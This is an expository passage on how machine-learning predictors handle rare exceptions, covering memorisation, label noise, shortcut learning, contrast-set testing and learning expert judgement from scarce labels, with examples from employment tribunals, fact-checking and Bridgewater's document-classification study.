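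The model would not have learned why the student passed, because a single pass fits several rules, and those rules may give different results for a student with a 3 in a different course and 8s elsewhere. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) describes the same difficulty mathematically. When a learner has few cases from a subpopulation, it has to retain almost every feature of them to be accurate, including accidental ones. With more cases, it can average out the accidental features and keep those most useful for recognising new cases.

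One example is sometimes enough if the learner already has the right structure. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, analysed a linear model, in which each feature adds its own contribution to the prediction. The training cases mostly contain at most one rare feature. Once the model has learned what the common features contribute, it can attribute the remainder to the rare one, even if that feature appeared only once. It can then predict the answer for a case that combines two rare features it has never seen together. When labels are noisy, however, the error in each rare feature's single label carries over into the prediction.

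The same researchers trained neural networks to add up three handwritten digits, with 9 as the rarest digit. A network that processed each digit separately did well on new combinations, while one that took the three images as a single input did much worse. In another test, networks that processed each image separately could also handle pairs of characters that had each appeared only once in training, provided they had memorised the training data. This design builds in the assumption that each image makes its own contribution to the total. Nobody knew whether the committee treated marks that way.

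### Tests on image classifiers

Measuring memorisation exactly would mean retraining a model without each case in turn. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared those trained on a given image with those that were not. They used three standard collections of labelled images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (100 categories) and ImageNet (1,000 categories). Memorisation mattered much less in MNIST, where the images vary little and each digit has many examples.

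About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen images lowered it by 2.6 points. The memorised images were therefore more useful than average, although many were outliers or had wrong labels.

Feldman and Zhang tested this more directly by looking for pairs in which one memorised training image clearly raised accuracy on one test image of the same class. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images. Of those test images, 1,298 depended on only one training image, as the theory predicts for singletons. In CIFAR-100, they removed the training images in such pairs and retrained the network. Accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the fall in overall accuracy, from 76.1% to 73.5%.

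Part of this effect comes from how people assembled the collections. The strongest pairs were almost always near duplicates or photographs taken together, and such pairs would be rare in the data given to a predictor of expert judgement. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker links, and most of these showed similar objects in unrelated photographs. Only 2.9% of the images in ImageNet's test set benefited.

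*Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) found a weakness in the memorisation score. If a case has near duplicates, removing one copy changes little, so the score is low even when the model has stored the content. In an experiment on a language model, texts with near duplicates scored lower than unique texts but were easier to extract. A low score therefore does not prove that a model has learned a general pattern.

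Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) later reduced memorisation on purpose. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, they gave each training image an arbitrary extra label and penalised the network if its internal representation made that label predictable. This raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, on the full ImageNet collection, but it gave no benefit when they trained on small fractions of ImageNet and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100. On a version of ImageNet with many rare classes, the network could no longer recognise the classes with few training images. However, suppressing memorisation helped a great deal when they added wrong labels to the training data.

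These results fit the theory fairly well, since memorisation should help when examples are scarce and hurt when labels are wrong. The gain on full ImageNet is weaker evidence against memorisation than it looks, because Becker and colleagues found that their penalty had partly moved memorisation into earlier layers of the network. When they suppressed memorisation in every layer, test accuracy did not improve.

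Privacy protection provides another test, because it limits what a model can learn from any one person's record. The usual method caps each case's influence on a training step and adds random noise. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) proved in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* that a simple neural network trained this way has a much higher error on long-tailed cases than on the data as a whole, and they found the same pattern in experiments on image collections. A hospital that trained a predictor this way could therefore lose accuracy mainly on unusual patients.

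Memorised examples also matter in models trained without labels. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) reports that removing the most memorised images from the training data reduced a model's accuracy on later tasks more than removing random ones. Language models may need to see a text more than once, at least to reproduce it word for word. *Position* (2026), a paper on how models change during training, cites evidence that they do, and that texts that seem to be exceptions often follow familiar templates.

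### Why exceptions resemble mistakes

Suppose an expert labels 2,000 cases and makes random errors on 2% of them, and 0.1% of the cases are true exceptions. About 40 labels will then be surprising because they are wrong, and about two because the case is an exception. So a surprising label has roughly a 1 in 21 chance of marking an exception.

This calculation assumes that there are only two possible labels, that experts are equally likely to mislabel any case, that their errors are independent, and that the predictor has learned the ordinary pattern well enough to detect every departure from it. If experts mislabelled only 0.1% of cases, half of the surprising labels would be exceptions.

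Under the original assumptions, a predictor that minimises its average error should ignore all 42 surprising labels, and so will get both exceptions wrong. This is consistent with Feldman's result that memorising a singleton is worthwhile only when its recorded label is more likely to be right than any other. If a case is unlike all the rest and the other data leave the two labels equally likely, a single label from this expert is 98% likely to be correct and is worth storing. If similar cases all have the opposite label, the label is worth storing only if the chance of an exception, before seeing that label, was above the expert's 2% error rate.

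Repetition changes the odds quickly. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a group of similar cases is exceptional, and every labelled case in the group has the surprising label:

| Similar cases, all with the surprising label | Chance that they are true exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 99% |

Random errors rarely agree, so even a second matching example is strong evidence of a real exception. But this reasoning fails if experts tend to make the same mistake on similar cases, because the repeated mistake would then look like a real exception. *APEX* (2026) cites earlier work that draws a similar distinction between uncertainty about valid but atypical cases, which can be reduced, and uncertainty from noisy labels, which cannot.

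Automatic filters have the same problem. *TailedCore* (2025) examined programs that learn what normal objects look like from images that include some defective ones. One method filtered out the defects but also lost most of the information about rare types of object, while another kept the rare types but also the defects. *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning* (2025) found that standard methods for correcting wrong labels worked less well on rare classes and could introduce new errors there. Rare classes also tend to have more wrong labels already, according to *CARE* (2026), so the assumption of equal error rates probably understates how often their labels are wrong.

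Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in their survey of the field, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, that current methods still confuse atypical cases with noise. An expert could recheck all 42 surprising labels in the example, much as the record of the student with the 2 was rechecked in 37steps.

### Reweighting, oversampling and synthetic examples

Reweighting multiplies the loss on rare cases so that they count for more in training. Oversampling shows the program the same cases several times. Showing a case ten times has the same effect on the total loss as giving it a weight of ten, so oversampling, like reweighting, adds no new data.

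Ordinary training can neglect a pattern that is still recoverable. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, give the example of telling cows from camels when most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. A network can learn the background first and then memorise the few cows on sand. It then fits every training image, so further training does little to teach it what a cow looks like. Giving those few cows ten times the weight would have little effect, because ten times a loss near zero is still near zero.

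Their method, memorisation-aware training (MAT), avoids this by using a second model's predictions for images that the second model was not trained on. Images with wrong predictions get more weight in training. The table compares MAT with standard training and with GroupDRO, an established method that gives more weight to the group with the highest loss. Each cell gives average accuracy, then accuracy on the worst group.

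| Data set | Standard training | GroupDRO | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% / 72.6% | 90.2% / 86.5% | 90.4% / 88.1% |
| CelebA | 95.6% / 47.2% | 93.1% / 88.3% | 92.4% / 90.5% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% / 67.9% | 80.6% / 73.4% | 79.4% / 74.6% |
| CivilComments | 83.1% / 69.5% | 84.2% / 73.8% | 84.3% / 74.0% |

The worst group improved on all four data sets, by as much as 43 points on CelebA, though the average usually fell somewhat. GroupDRO requires a group label for every training case. MAT does not, but Bayat and colleagues used known groups to choose which version of the model to keep for these results. Without any group labels, MAT's advantage over standard training on CivilComments shrank to about one point.

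All these groups were large enough for researchers to identify and to measure accuracy on each one separately. A single case is harder to handle. A hundred copies of the student with the 2 would make a program more certain to pass that student, but the copies would fit the same competing rules as the original, so they wouldn't show which rule is right. Extra weight can also magnify mistakes. If a program gave more weight to all 42 surprising labels in the earlier example, about 95% of the extra weight would go to wrong labels. MAT could have this problem too, since a second model's prediction would also differ from a wrong label.

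Synthetic examples are new cases that a program makes from existing ones. A common method places them partway between two rare cases. Suppose one student passed with a 2 in mechanics and 10s elsewhere, and another passed with a 2 in optics and 10s elsewhere. A synthetic student halfway between them has a 6 in both subjects and 10s in the rest. That is an ordinary pass, so it contains no information about very low marks. Blending can also make it harder for a model to memorise rare cases. Becker and colleagues found that mixup, which trains a network on blends of pairs of cases, reduced memorisation without eliminating it.

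Another approach is to change a single case slightly and keep its label. This works well if someone knows which changes leave the label correct. For example, a photograph of a cow still shows a cow when reversed. For the exceptional student, a designer would have to know whether the committee would still have passed someone with a 1 in place of the 2, or with 8s in place of the 10s. The synthetic cases would record the designer's guess about the committee's rule, and the program would learn that guess as if the committee had made the decisions.

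New real cases do add information, and the table of repeated labels suggests that two or three can be enough to tell an exception from a random error. But at a frequency of 1 in 2,000, an expert would have to label about 6,000 randomly chosen cases to find three on average, and for a rare disease there may not be that many patients.

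## Employment tribunal rulings and patterns learned only in part

A predictor can train on thousands of suitable cases, score fairly well, and still learn only part of what decided them. A study of UK employment tribunals shows how this can happen. These tribunals settle disputes between workers and employers, such as claims of unfair dismissal or unpaid wages, and one judgment often covers several claims.

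For *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) collected 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. Their models had to predict whether the claimant won, lost or got some other result, such as an order for more evidence. For each claim, the models received a description of about four words and a summary of the facts of about 80 words, both extracted from the published judgment by language models. DeepSeek, a language model, also read the judgments and labelled the outcomes of 32,030 claims for training. A human expert read the full judgments to label the other 1,128 claims for testing.

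The study scored predictions by macro-F1, which starts from a separate score for each outcome:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For wins, precision is the share of predicted wins that were actual wins, and recall is the share of actual wins that the model predicted. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes, so "other" results, which make up only 12% of claims, count as much as losses.

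The best model, a linear classifier based on three-word phrases, scored 0.623. DeepSeek scored 0.47 when prompted without examples and 0.54 with five. Two law PhD students specialising in employment law scored about 0.51 using the same descriptions and summaries.

The classifier had trained on 32,030 outcomes from the same tribunal, so it could learn how often each type of claim succeeds. The students worked from written guidance and were expected to spend 90 seconds on each claim. The classifier's better predictions therefore don't show that it understood employment law better than the students did. Some of the labels also had little to do with a judge's opinion, because the study counted withdrawn and settled claims as losses.

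### Wording that gave outcomes away

Judges write a judgment to explain a decision they have already reached. The summaries were supposed to leave out the outcome, but some phrases still revealed it. For 289 of the test claims (25.6%), at least one of the students marked the claim as revealing the result. All the standard classifiers did better on these claims than on the rest, except one that used only single words and so could not recognise phrases.

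Watson and colleagues then had DeepSeek flag any of the best model's 5,000 phrases that might reveal an outcome. It flagged 200, including "claimant failed to", which the model associated with losing, and "unauthorised deduction from", which it associated with winning. The table shows the results of training or testing models with and without these phrases.

| Phrases available to the model | Macro-F1 (out of 100) |
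|---|---|
| All 5,000 in training and testing | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.1 |
| All in training, flagged phrases removed for testing | 60.9 |
| Flagged phrases removed before training | 61.6 |

A model using only the 200 phrases beat the students, who had seen the same wording. Yet removing the phrases lowered the original model's score by only 1.4 points, and a model trained without them did almost as well as the original. With 1,128 test claims, differences this small may be partly due to chance. Watson and colleagues conclude that models use giveaway phrases when these are available, but can also find useful information elsewhere.

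The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second, because the list of phrases was unreliable. When a law professor and a PhD candidate checked 30 phrases, they agreed on 73% of them. DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on only 53%. "Unauthorised deduction from" may just name the type of claim, which a lawyer would know before the hearing. The list may also have missed other giveaways, and the retrained model could have relied on those. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a similar problem with a hiring tool that Amazon trained on past decisions. Removing applicants' names did not stop it from favouring men, because it could infer gender from the names of women's colleges.

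A model that relies on such phrases will tend to fail on exceptions. Suppose a claimant failed to use the employer's appeal procedure, but the tribunal still found the dismissal unfair. The words "claimant failed to" would push the prediction towards a loss, even if the summary contained the deciding fact. The phrases are no help to someone deciding whether to bring a claim, since nobody has written the judgment yet. Watson and colleagues cite earlier work on the European Court of Human Rights, where predictions got worse when researchers replaced summaries of judgments with documents from before the decision. Some of that drop may have occurred because the earlier documents lacked relevant facts.

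### Partial patterns in cases and in predictors

The phrase "partial pattern" can describe either a case that has only some of the cues an expert looks for or a predictor whose output depends on only some of those cues. The predictor's flaw can stay hidden as long as the cues usually appear together.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, explain how a network that has learned only some of the features that identify an object can fail when those features are missing. A picture of a car usually shows headlights, wheels and windows, and any of these is enough to identify it. But a car photographed from the front may show no wheels, and a network that has learned to recognise cars only by their wheels will miss it.

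In their simplest example, each of two classes has two identifying features. Both features appear in 80% of the pictures, only the first in 10%, and only the second in the remaining 10%. A network quickly learns one feature for each class, which is enough to classify 90% of the training pictures correctly. Those pictures then have almost no further influence on training, and the other 10% are too few to teach the network the second feature, so it memorises them by their accidental details. It then classifies all the training pictures correctly, but only 90% of new ones. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a more general version of this result for a type of two-layer network.

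A network's random starting values affect which of the two features it learns, so averaging several networks can cover both. On the CIFAR-100 images, ten networks of the same design averaged 71.7% accuracy individually and reached 76.9% when combined. In the theory, averaging works because the two features are equally easy to learn.

### Three cues that matter only together

In the car example a single cue is enough, but an expert may react only to a combination of cues. Suppose an expert gives a score of 10 when three cues are all present and 0 otherwise. If each cue is present in 10% of cases, independently of the others, all three appear together in 0.1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

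The table shows the expected make-up of 2,000 labelled cases and the predictions of the additive model with the lowest squared error on them.

| Cues present | Cases | Expert's score | Additive model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,458 | 0 | −0.02 |
| One | 486 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Two | 54 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Three | 2 | 10 | 0.28 |

The model adds 0.1 points to its prediction for each cue, because the 200 cases with a given cue average 0.1 (two score 10 and the rest score 0), while cases without the cue average 0. Its predictions are within 0.2 points of the expert's score on 1,998 cases and almost 10 points too low on the other two. The 54 cases with two cues don't help the model, because the expert gives them the same score as cases with none.

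The model still ranks the two exceptions above everything else. If the task were only to pick out the high-scoring cases, a cutoff between 0.18 and 0.28 would match the expert perfectly. But the developer would have only two cases to set that cutoff with. Some samples of 2,000 would contain no exceptions, and a model trained on one of those would predict 0 for everything.

An additive model cannot reproduce an expert's judgements when two cues cancel each other, whatever cutoff it uses. Suppose an expert flags cases with cue A alone or cue B alone, but not cases with both or neither. In an additive model, the scores for A alone and B alone have the same sum as the scores for both and neither. If A alone and B alone both score above the cutoff, at least one of the other two must as well, and the model will flag that case wrongly.

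A more flexible model can represent combinations, but it has to find the right one. With 20 features, there are (20 × 19 × 18) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 1,140 possible combinations of three. If each feature is present in 10% of cases, the evidence for each combination quickly runs out:

| Features in the combination | Possible combinations | Expected cases showing each, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 200 |
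| 2 | 190 | 20 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 2 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 0.2 |

Two high-scoring cases can be enough to identify the three cues behind an exception if the labels are perfect and the developer knows that exactly three cues matter. There is an 84% chance that the two cases share only those cues. But if the expert mislabels 2% of cases at random, about six of the other combinations will appear exactly once, in a mislabelled case, and each will look like a rare exception. The expert could identify the real exception by naming the cues behind a score, which is one reason to collect explanations along with labels.

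### Why training favours the simpler part

Training tends to find simple functions, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed how strong it can be by training networks on joined pairs of pictures. In one class, a handwritten 0 always appeared with a car, and in the other, a handwritten 1 always appeared with a truck. Four different networks learned to tell the classes apart perfectly from the digit alone. Randomly swapping the vehicles did not change their output, even though one of the networks could reach 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

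In another of their experiments, a simple feature could predict the label 95% of the time, while several complex features could predict it every time. The networks used only the simple feature and got about 5% of new cases wrong. They had enough data to learn the complex features, since networks trained without the simple one reached 100% accuracy. Every network relied on the same feature, so averaging several of them didn't solve the problem, although it does in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory.

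*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later proved a similar result for small networks and found the same tendency in networks trained on photographs. The bias is sometimes less extreme. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) found that complex features keep some of their influence when the simple ones predict the label only in certain subgroups.

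A simple cue is a shortcut only if it isn't the reason for the expert's label. Geirhos and colleagues, who grouped many such failures under the name shortcut learning, trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes, and its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. In the tribunal data, a phrase such as "claimant failed to" is similarly easy to learn, but whether an employer acted reasonably depends on several facts taken together, and their wording varies from case to case.

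Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an explanation of when a network will give up a simple cue for a better one. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, measured in bits:

total length = bits to describe the rule + N × average bits to correct the rule's prediction for each case

Here N is the number of training cases. A complex rule takes more bits to describe but needs fewer corrections, so it becomes the shorter option when:

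N > extra bits to describe the complex rule / bits it saves per case

If the complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per case, the switch to it comes at 10,000 cases. If the exceptions it explains were a tenth as common, it would save about 0.01 bits per case, and the switch would come at about 100,000 cases.

Marty and colleagues tested this on images of coloured digits. The networks had to decide whether each digit was above or below 5, and the colour was an easier but less reliable guide. Across many versions of the task, the predicted switching points had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed ones, though real networks switched gradually. More data did not always help, because when the images also carried complicated watermarks that predicted the training labels better than the digits did, networks with enough data switched from the digits to the watermarks,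 which would be useless on images from elsewhere.

Developers can't use the theory to predict which cues a network will find simple, because the researchers estimated each rule's complexity from how quickly a network learned it. The theory also assumes that each candidate rule uses a separate set of features, whereas real predictors often blend them. Still, it gives a reason to expect pretrained models to do better, because they have already learned much of the structure that a complex rule needs and so have less left to learn.

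### Shortcuts in current language models

Pretraining follows a similar order. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) found that transformers, the networks behind most language models, first learn how small groups of words interact and only later learn interactions among larger groups. Current models can handle many complex patterns by the end of training, but they still use simple cues when these are available.

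*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested how well eight language models decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, a widely used collection of such pairs, the contradicting sentences often contain words like "not" and "never", so the second sentence alone can reveal the answer. Another collection, ANLI, was designed to avoid such cues.

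The researchers removed every noun from the sentences and measured how much of its above-chance performance each system kept. Systems that answered directly kept 36–72% on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, though its test was smaller.

To rule out the possibility that the models had memorised MNLI during pretraining, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested them on new pairs based on text from after 1 September 2026. When they removed the nouns, all eight models did better on pairs written in MNLI's style than on pairs written to avoid its cues. When they kept only the nouns and verbs, which removed words like "not", the seven models tested this way did better on the pairs without the cues.

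But the models could also do the task properly. When the sentences were intact, they correctly classified 93–98% of the pairs that lacked the usual cues. So a model can learn the full pattern and still rely on part of it, and a high score on MNLI doesn't show whether it is using the whole pattern or only part.

Testing on held-out data doesn't solve this problem. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake news and sarcasm detectors, points out that a random split leaves the same shortcut in both the training and test data. In its data, the shortcut was text length. The tribunal study took its training and test claims from different judgments, but judges had written all of those judgments after reaching a decision.

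### Changing one cue at a time

A more direct test is to change only one cue in a case and see whether the prediction changes when the expert's judgement does. For the tribunal model, a tester could replace "failed to appeal" with "did not appeal", which should not change the prediction. The tester could then restore the wording and change a fact that matters, such as whether the employer held a disciplinary hearing. If a lawyer would now expect a different outcome, the prediction should change too.

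Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make small edits of this kind to ten collections of language tasks. Most of the edits changed the right answer. Models performed up to 25% worse on the edited cases than on the originals. For many of the collections, making about 1,000 edited cases took roughly one person-week.

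Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, ran a similar test on language models after a question about a car wash spread on social media. The user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash their car. Many models recommended walking, although the car has to be there. A model that answers "drive" may have used this fact, or it may just be biased towards driving. The tester can find out by changing the errand to buying a gift card at the car wash, which makes walking the better choice.

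The researchers wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios. In each pair, one scenario had a hidden requirement that made the more demanding option necessary, and one small edit removed that requirement from the other. The table shows how often the July 2026 versions of four of the ten models chose the demanding option.

| | Requirement present | Requirement removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
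| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of the ten models on the first column alone, but fourth when Li and colleagues compared the two columns, because it often chose the demanding option unnecessarily. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only scenarios on which most raters agreed.

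Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash for seven models with downloadable weights. Each model's preference for walking fell with distance in nearly the same way as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, but it was lower by a roughly constant amount. The models in effect added points for a short distance and subtracted points for a car wash, much like the additive model with three cues. A person would ignore the distance because the car has to be there. At 100 metres, six of the seven models still preferred walking.

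Gardner and colleagues warn that tests like these can reveal a fault but can't prove that a model has none. In the example with three cues, adding one cue to a case that has none changes the expert's score by 0 and the additive model's by 0.1, so the model seems fine. A tester finds the fault only by adding the third cue to a case that already has the other two, which raises the expert's score by 10 and the model's by 0.1. To check every combination of three among 20 features, the expert would have to score at least one edited case for each of the 1,140 combinations.

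A prediction that doesn't change is also hard to interpret, because the model may be ignoring the cue or using another cue in its place. A model could predict fairly well from the 200 tribunal phrases alone, yet removing them from the test claims made little difference to the model trained on everything. If the deciding fact was never in the input, as may have happened with the examination committee, the tester can't edit it.

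Developers can also train on the edited cases, but this can backfire. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) shows that if the edits change only some of the cues that matter, the model may learn to ignore the others and do worse than it would with no edited cases. Suppose lawyers turned lost dismissal claims into won ones by changing only whether the employer held a hearing. The employee's conduct would be the same in both versions, so the model could learn to ignore it.

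## Fact checks and investment documents when expert labels are scarce

Collecting more cases, checking surprising labels and editing cases all take an expert's time. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a page by the research organisation Ought, estimates that a single label could take five hours when the judgement needs research and discussion. Slides about the same project, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments*, tentatively estimate that a careful rating of a technical lecture takes two hours of expertise, or about $100. At that price, the 32,030 training labels in the tribunal study would have cost about $3.2 million.

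Two projects, eight years apart, tried to use less expert time. The first used people's quick guesses to predict their considered answers. The second bought cheap labels from non-experts and had experts recheck only some of them.

### Quick guesses in place of slow judgements

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) describes the first project, which the University of Oxford and Ought ran together. Volunteers gave the probability that a statement was true. Some statements required estimation, such as "a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg". Others were claims by American politicians and journalists that professional fact-checkers had already assessed.

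For an estimation question, each volunteer had 15 seconds to give a quick answer, 60 more to revise it, and another 180 to reach a slow answer. The periods for political claims were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, and volunteers could search the web. The project collected 18,577 judgements from 619 people on 2,379 estimation questions, and 7,974 judgements from 594 people on 1,769 political claims.

The task was to predict a particular person's slow answer, whether or not it was correct. The researchers hid most of the slow judgements during training to imitate a project that could collect only a few. The table shows the mean squared error of one of their best methods, which pooled everyone's answers to a question and fitted a trend over time.

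| Slow judgements left in the training data | Political claims | Estimation questions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| About 10% | 0.126 | 0.107 |
| About 3% | 0.127 | 0.114 |
| None needed: always answer 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |

Quick judgements were a fairly good substitute for slow ones, but even with all the slow judgements, the method was only slightly better than always answering 50%. With only 3% of the slow judgements, it kept about 70% of that advantage on political claims and 60% on estimation questions. With all of them, its typical error (root mean square) on political claims was about 35 percentage points, compared with 37 for always answering 50%.

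Evans and colleagues concluded that their data set was unlikely to be a good test of the idea, for three main reasons. Quick and slow answers were too alike, which left less to predict than the researchers had hoped. Differences between people were hard to tell from noise, partly because half the volunteers answered five questions or fewer, and the best two-thirds may not have differed in skill. There were also fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, too few for the models to learn from the wording which questions people would find hard.

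That last problem matters most for exceptions. The method in the table ignored the wording and relied on other people's answers to the same question, so it could not make a specific prediction for a claim that nobody had judged. Evans and colleagues suggested collecting millions of questions, mostly with quick answers, or choosing a task where pretrained language models would help.

Evans and colleagues describe a video lecture that seems useful at first but turns out, after hours of checking, to be full of mistakes. Suppose quick and slow verdicts agree on 95% of lectures, and every quick verdict on the other 5% is wrong. A predictor trained on quick verdicts learns the wrong answer for that 5%, even with millions of examples. Averaging the verdicts of a hundred viewers doesn't help if they all missed the same mistakes. These exceptions are the reason to collect slow judgements. To get them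 right, the predictor needs slow labels on such lectures and some feature that distinguishes them from good ones.

A psychological model of how people decide can also supply training labels when human judgements are scarce. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) predicted how often people would choose one gamble over another. They first trained a neural network on a psychological model's answers to about 100,000 invented problems, then fine-tuned it on a small set of real choices. In a competition with only 90 problems, 30 of them reserved for testing, the network's mean squared error was 0.0053, compared with 0.0099 for the psychological model alone and 0.0739 for a similar network trained only on the real choices.

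With about 10,000 real problems, the head start made almost no difference (0.00945 against 0.00947). A theory supplies the regularities that psychologists already know, which is most useful when data are scarce. A model still has to learn from real choices how people depart from the theory.

### Investors' judgements about documents

By 2026, pretrained models had largely removed the difficulty with wording. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, fine-tuned one to sort documents as investors at the hedge fund Bridgewater would. They tested it on six tasks, three of which were classifications: whether a news article is relevant to a senior investment professional, whether a central bank document signals the direction of interest rates, and whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question. In two other tasks, one using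 documents and the other emails, the model had to find where the boilerplate begins. In the last, it had to decide whether a research document contains any one-off analysis among its recurring text, and where that analysis ends.

Investors find these tasks easy but struggle to explain their decisions. They marked an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland as irrelevant and one about his threat of new tariffs on China as relevant, although both combine geopolitics and finance. Su and colleagues had experts write detailed instructions to try to convey such distinctions to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The table gives each model's average accuracy over the six tasks.

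| Model (2026 release) | Short instructions | Expert instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | 48.5% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | 45.6% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 47.2% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 (March) | 47.2% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February) | 50.1% | 74.3% |

In one improvement, the experts replaced a yes-or-no question about relevance with three classes: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. For example, news of a small company's flotation is financially relevant but too narrow to interest an investor who follows whole economies.

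Su and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, a model with downloadable weights. Its average accuracy rose from 44.8% to 84.7%. It made 29.8% fewer mistakes than GPT-5.5 with expert instructions and cost about a fourteenth as much to run. The 40-point rise probably overstates the benefit of training on the labels, because the starting figure is close to what the frontier models scored with short instructions, and better instructions alone raised those models' scores by 24 to 32 points.

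Su and colleagues also report that alternating batches from the different tasks improved accuracy by 12.1% over mixing the tasks within each batch, and that changing the loss function improved it by 10.1%. They give no comparable figure for the experts' corrections to the labels, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from expert judgement.

The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* notes that the figures come from the team's own evaluation and that both companies involved benefit from a good result. The researchers work at Bridgewater AIA Labs, which is building an "artificial investor", and the publisher, Thinking Machines Lab, sells the training service they used.

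The comparison is also out of date, because developers have released several stronger models since May 2026. There seems to be no published test of them on these six tasks, and the nearest results are for other tasks. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 could score in the mid-80s on turning questions into database queries, where people score about 93%. OpenAI's November customer story, *Hebbia sees improvements in financial research with GPT-6 Astra*, reports that 99.5% of the excerpts the model cited were relevant to the question. Neither result shows whether a later model would match the investors' choices without their labels.

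Even if the 84.7% is exactly right, it is almost no evidence of accuracy on rare documents. If 1% of the documents are exceptions, getting them all wrong lowers the score by only one point. The fine-tuned model leads GPT-5.5 by 6.5 points, so it could be better on average and still be worse on exceptions. The study reports no separate scores for unusual documents.

### What the experts never saw

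Su and colleagues began with labels from outside vendors whose workers were not experts. Models trained on these labels did badly, and the researchers found that many of the labels were wrong. They then trained a model on the vendors' labels, ran it on the same documents, and had an investor decide only the cases where its prediction differed from the vendors' label. They reasoned that if a model cannot reproduce a label it was trained on, either the case is hard or the label is wrong.

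Whether this procedure finds an exception depends on what the non-expert first wrote and what the model learned.

| Non-expert's label for the exception | Model's answer | Does an investor see it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows the usual pattern | Yes | The investor confirms the label |
| Right | Repeats the memorised label | No | The right label stays, unchecked |
| Wrong, follows the usual pattern | Follows the usual pattern | No | The wrong label stays |
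| Wrong, follows the usual pattern | Departs from the pattern | Yes | The investor corrects the label |

The third row is the most worrying, because exceptions are the cases that non-experts are most likely to get wrong. Suppose a later article reported that the Greenland dispute had led to tariffs on European goods. A worker used to marking Greenland stories as irrelevant might mark this one irrelevant too. A model trained on that worker's labels would probably make the same mistake, and no investor would read the article. The fourth row is more hopeful, since a pretrained model may have learned enough about tariffs to classify the article as relevant despite its training label.

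Suppose non-experts label 10,000 documents, 100 of which are exceptions. They mislabel 15% of the ordinary documents and recognise only 20 of the exceptions. A model that always follows the correct pattern for ordinary documents will disagree with the 1,485 wrong labels on ordinary documents and the 20 right labels on exceptions. If investors read only these 1,505 documents and correct the labels, the share of wrong labels falls from 15.7% to 0.8%. But all 80 remaining mistakes are exceptions, so a model retrained on the cleaned labels would learn the wrong answer for four exceptions out of five. Investors could detect the problem by also checking a random 500 of the documents on which the model and label agreed, which would contain about five mistakes.

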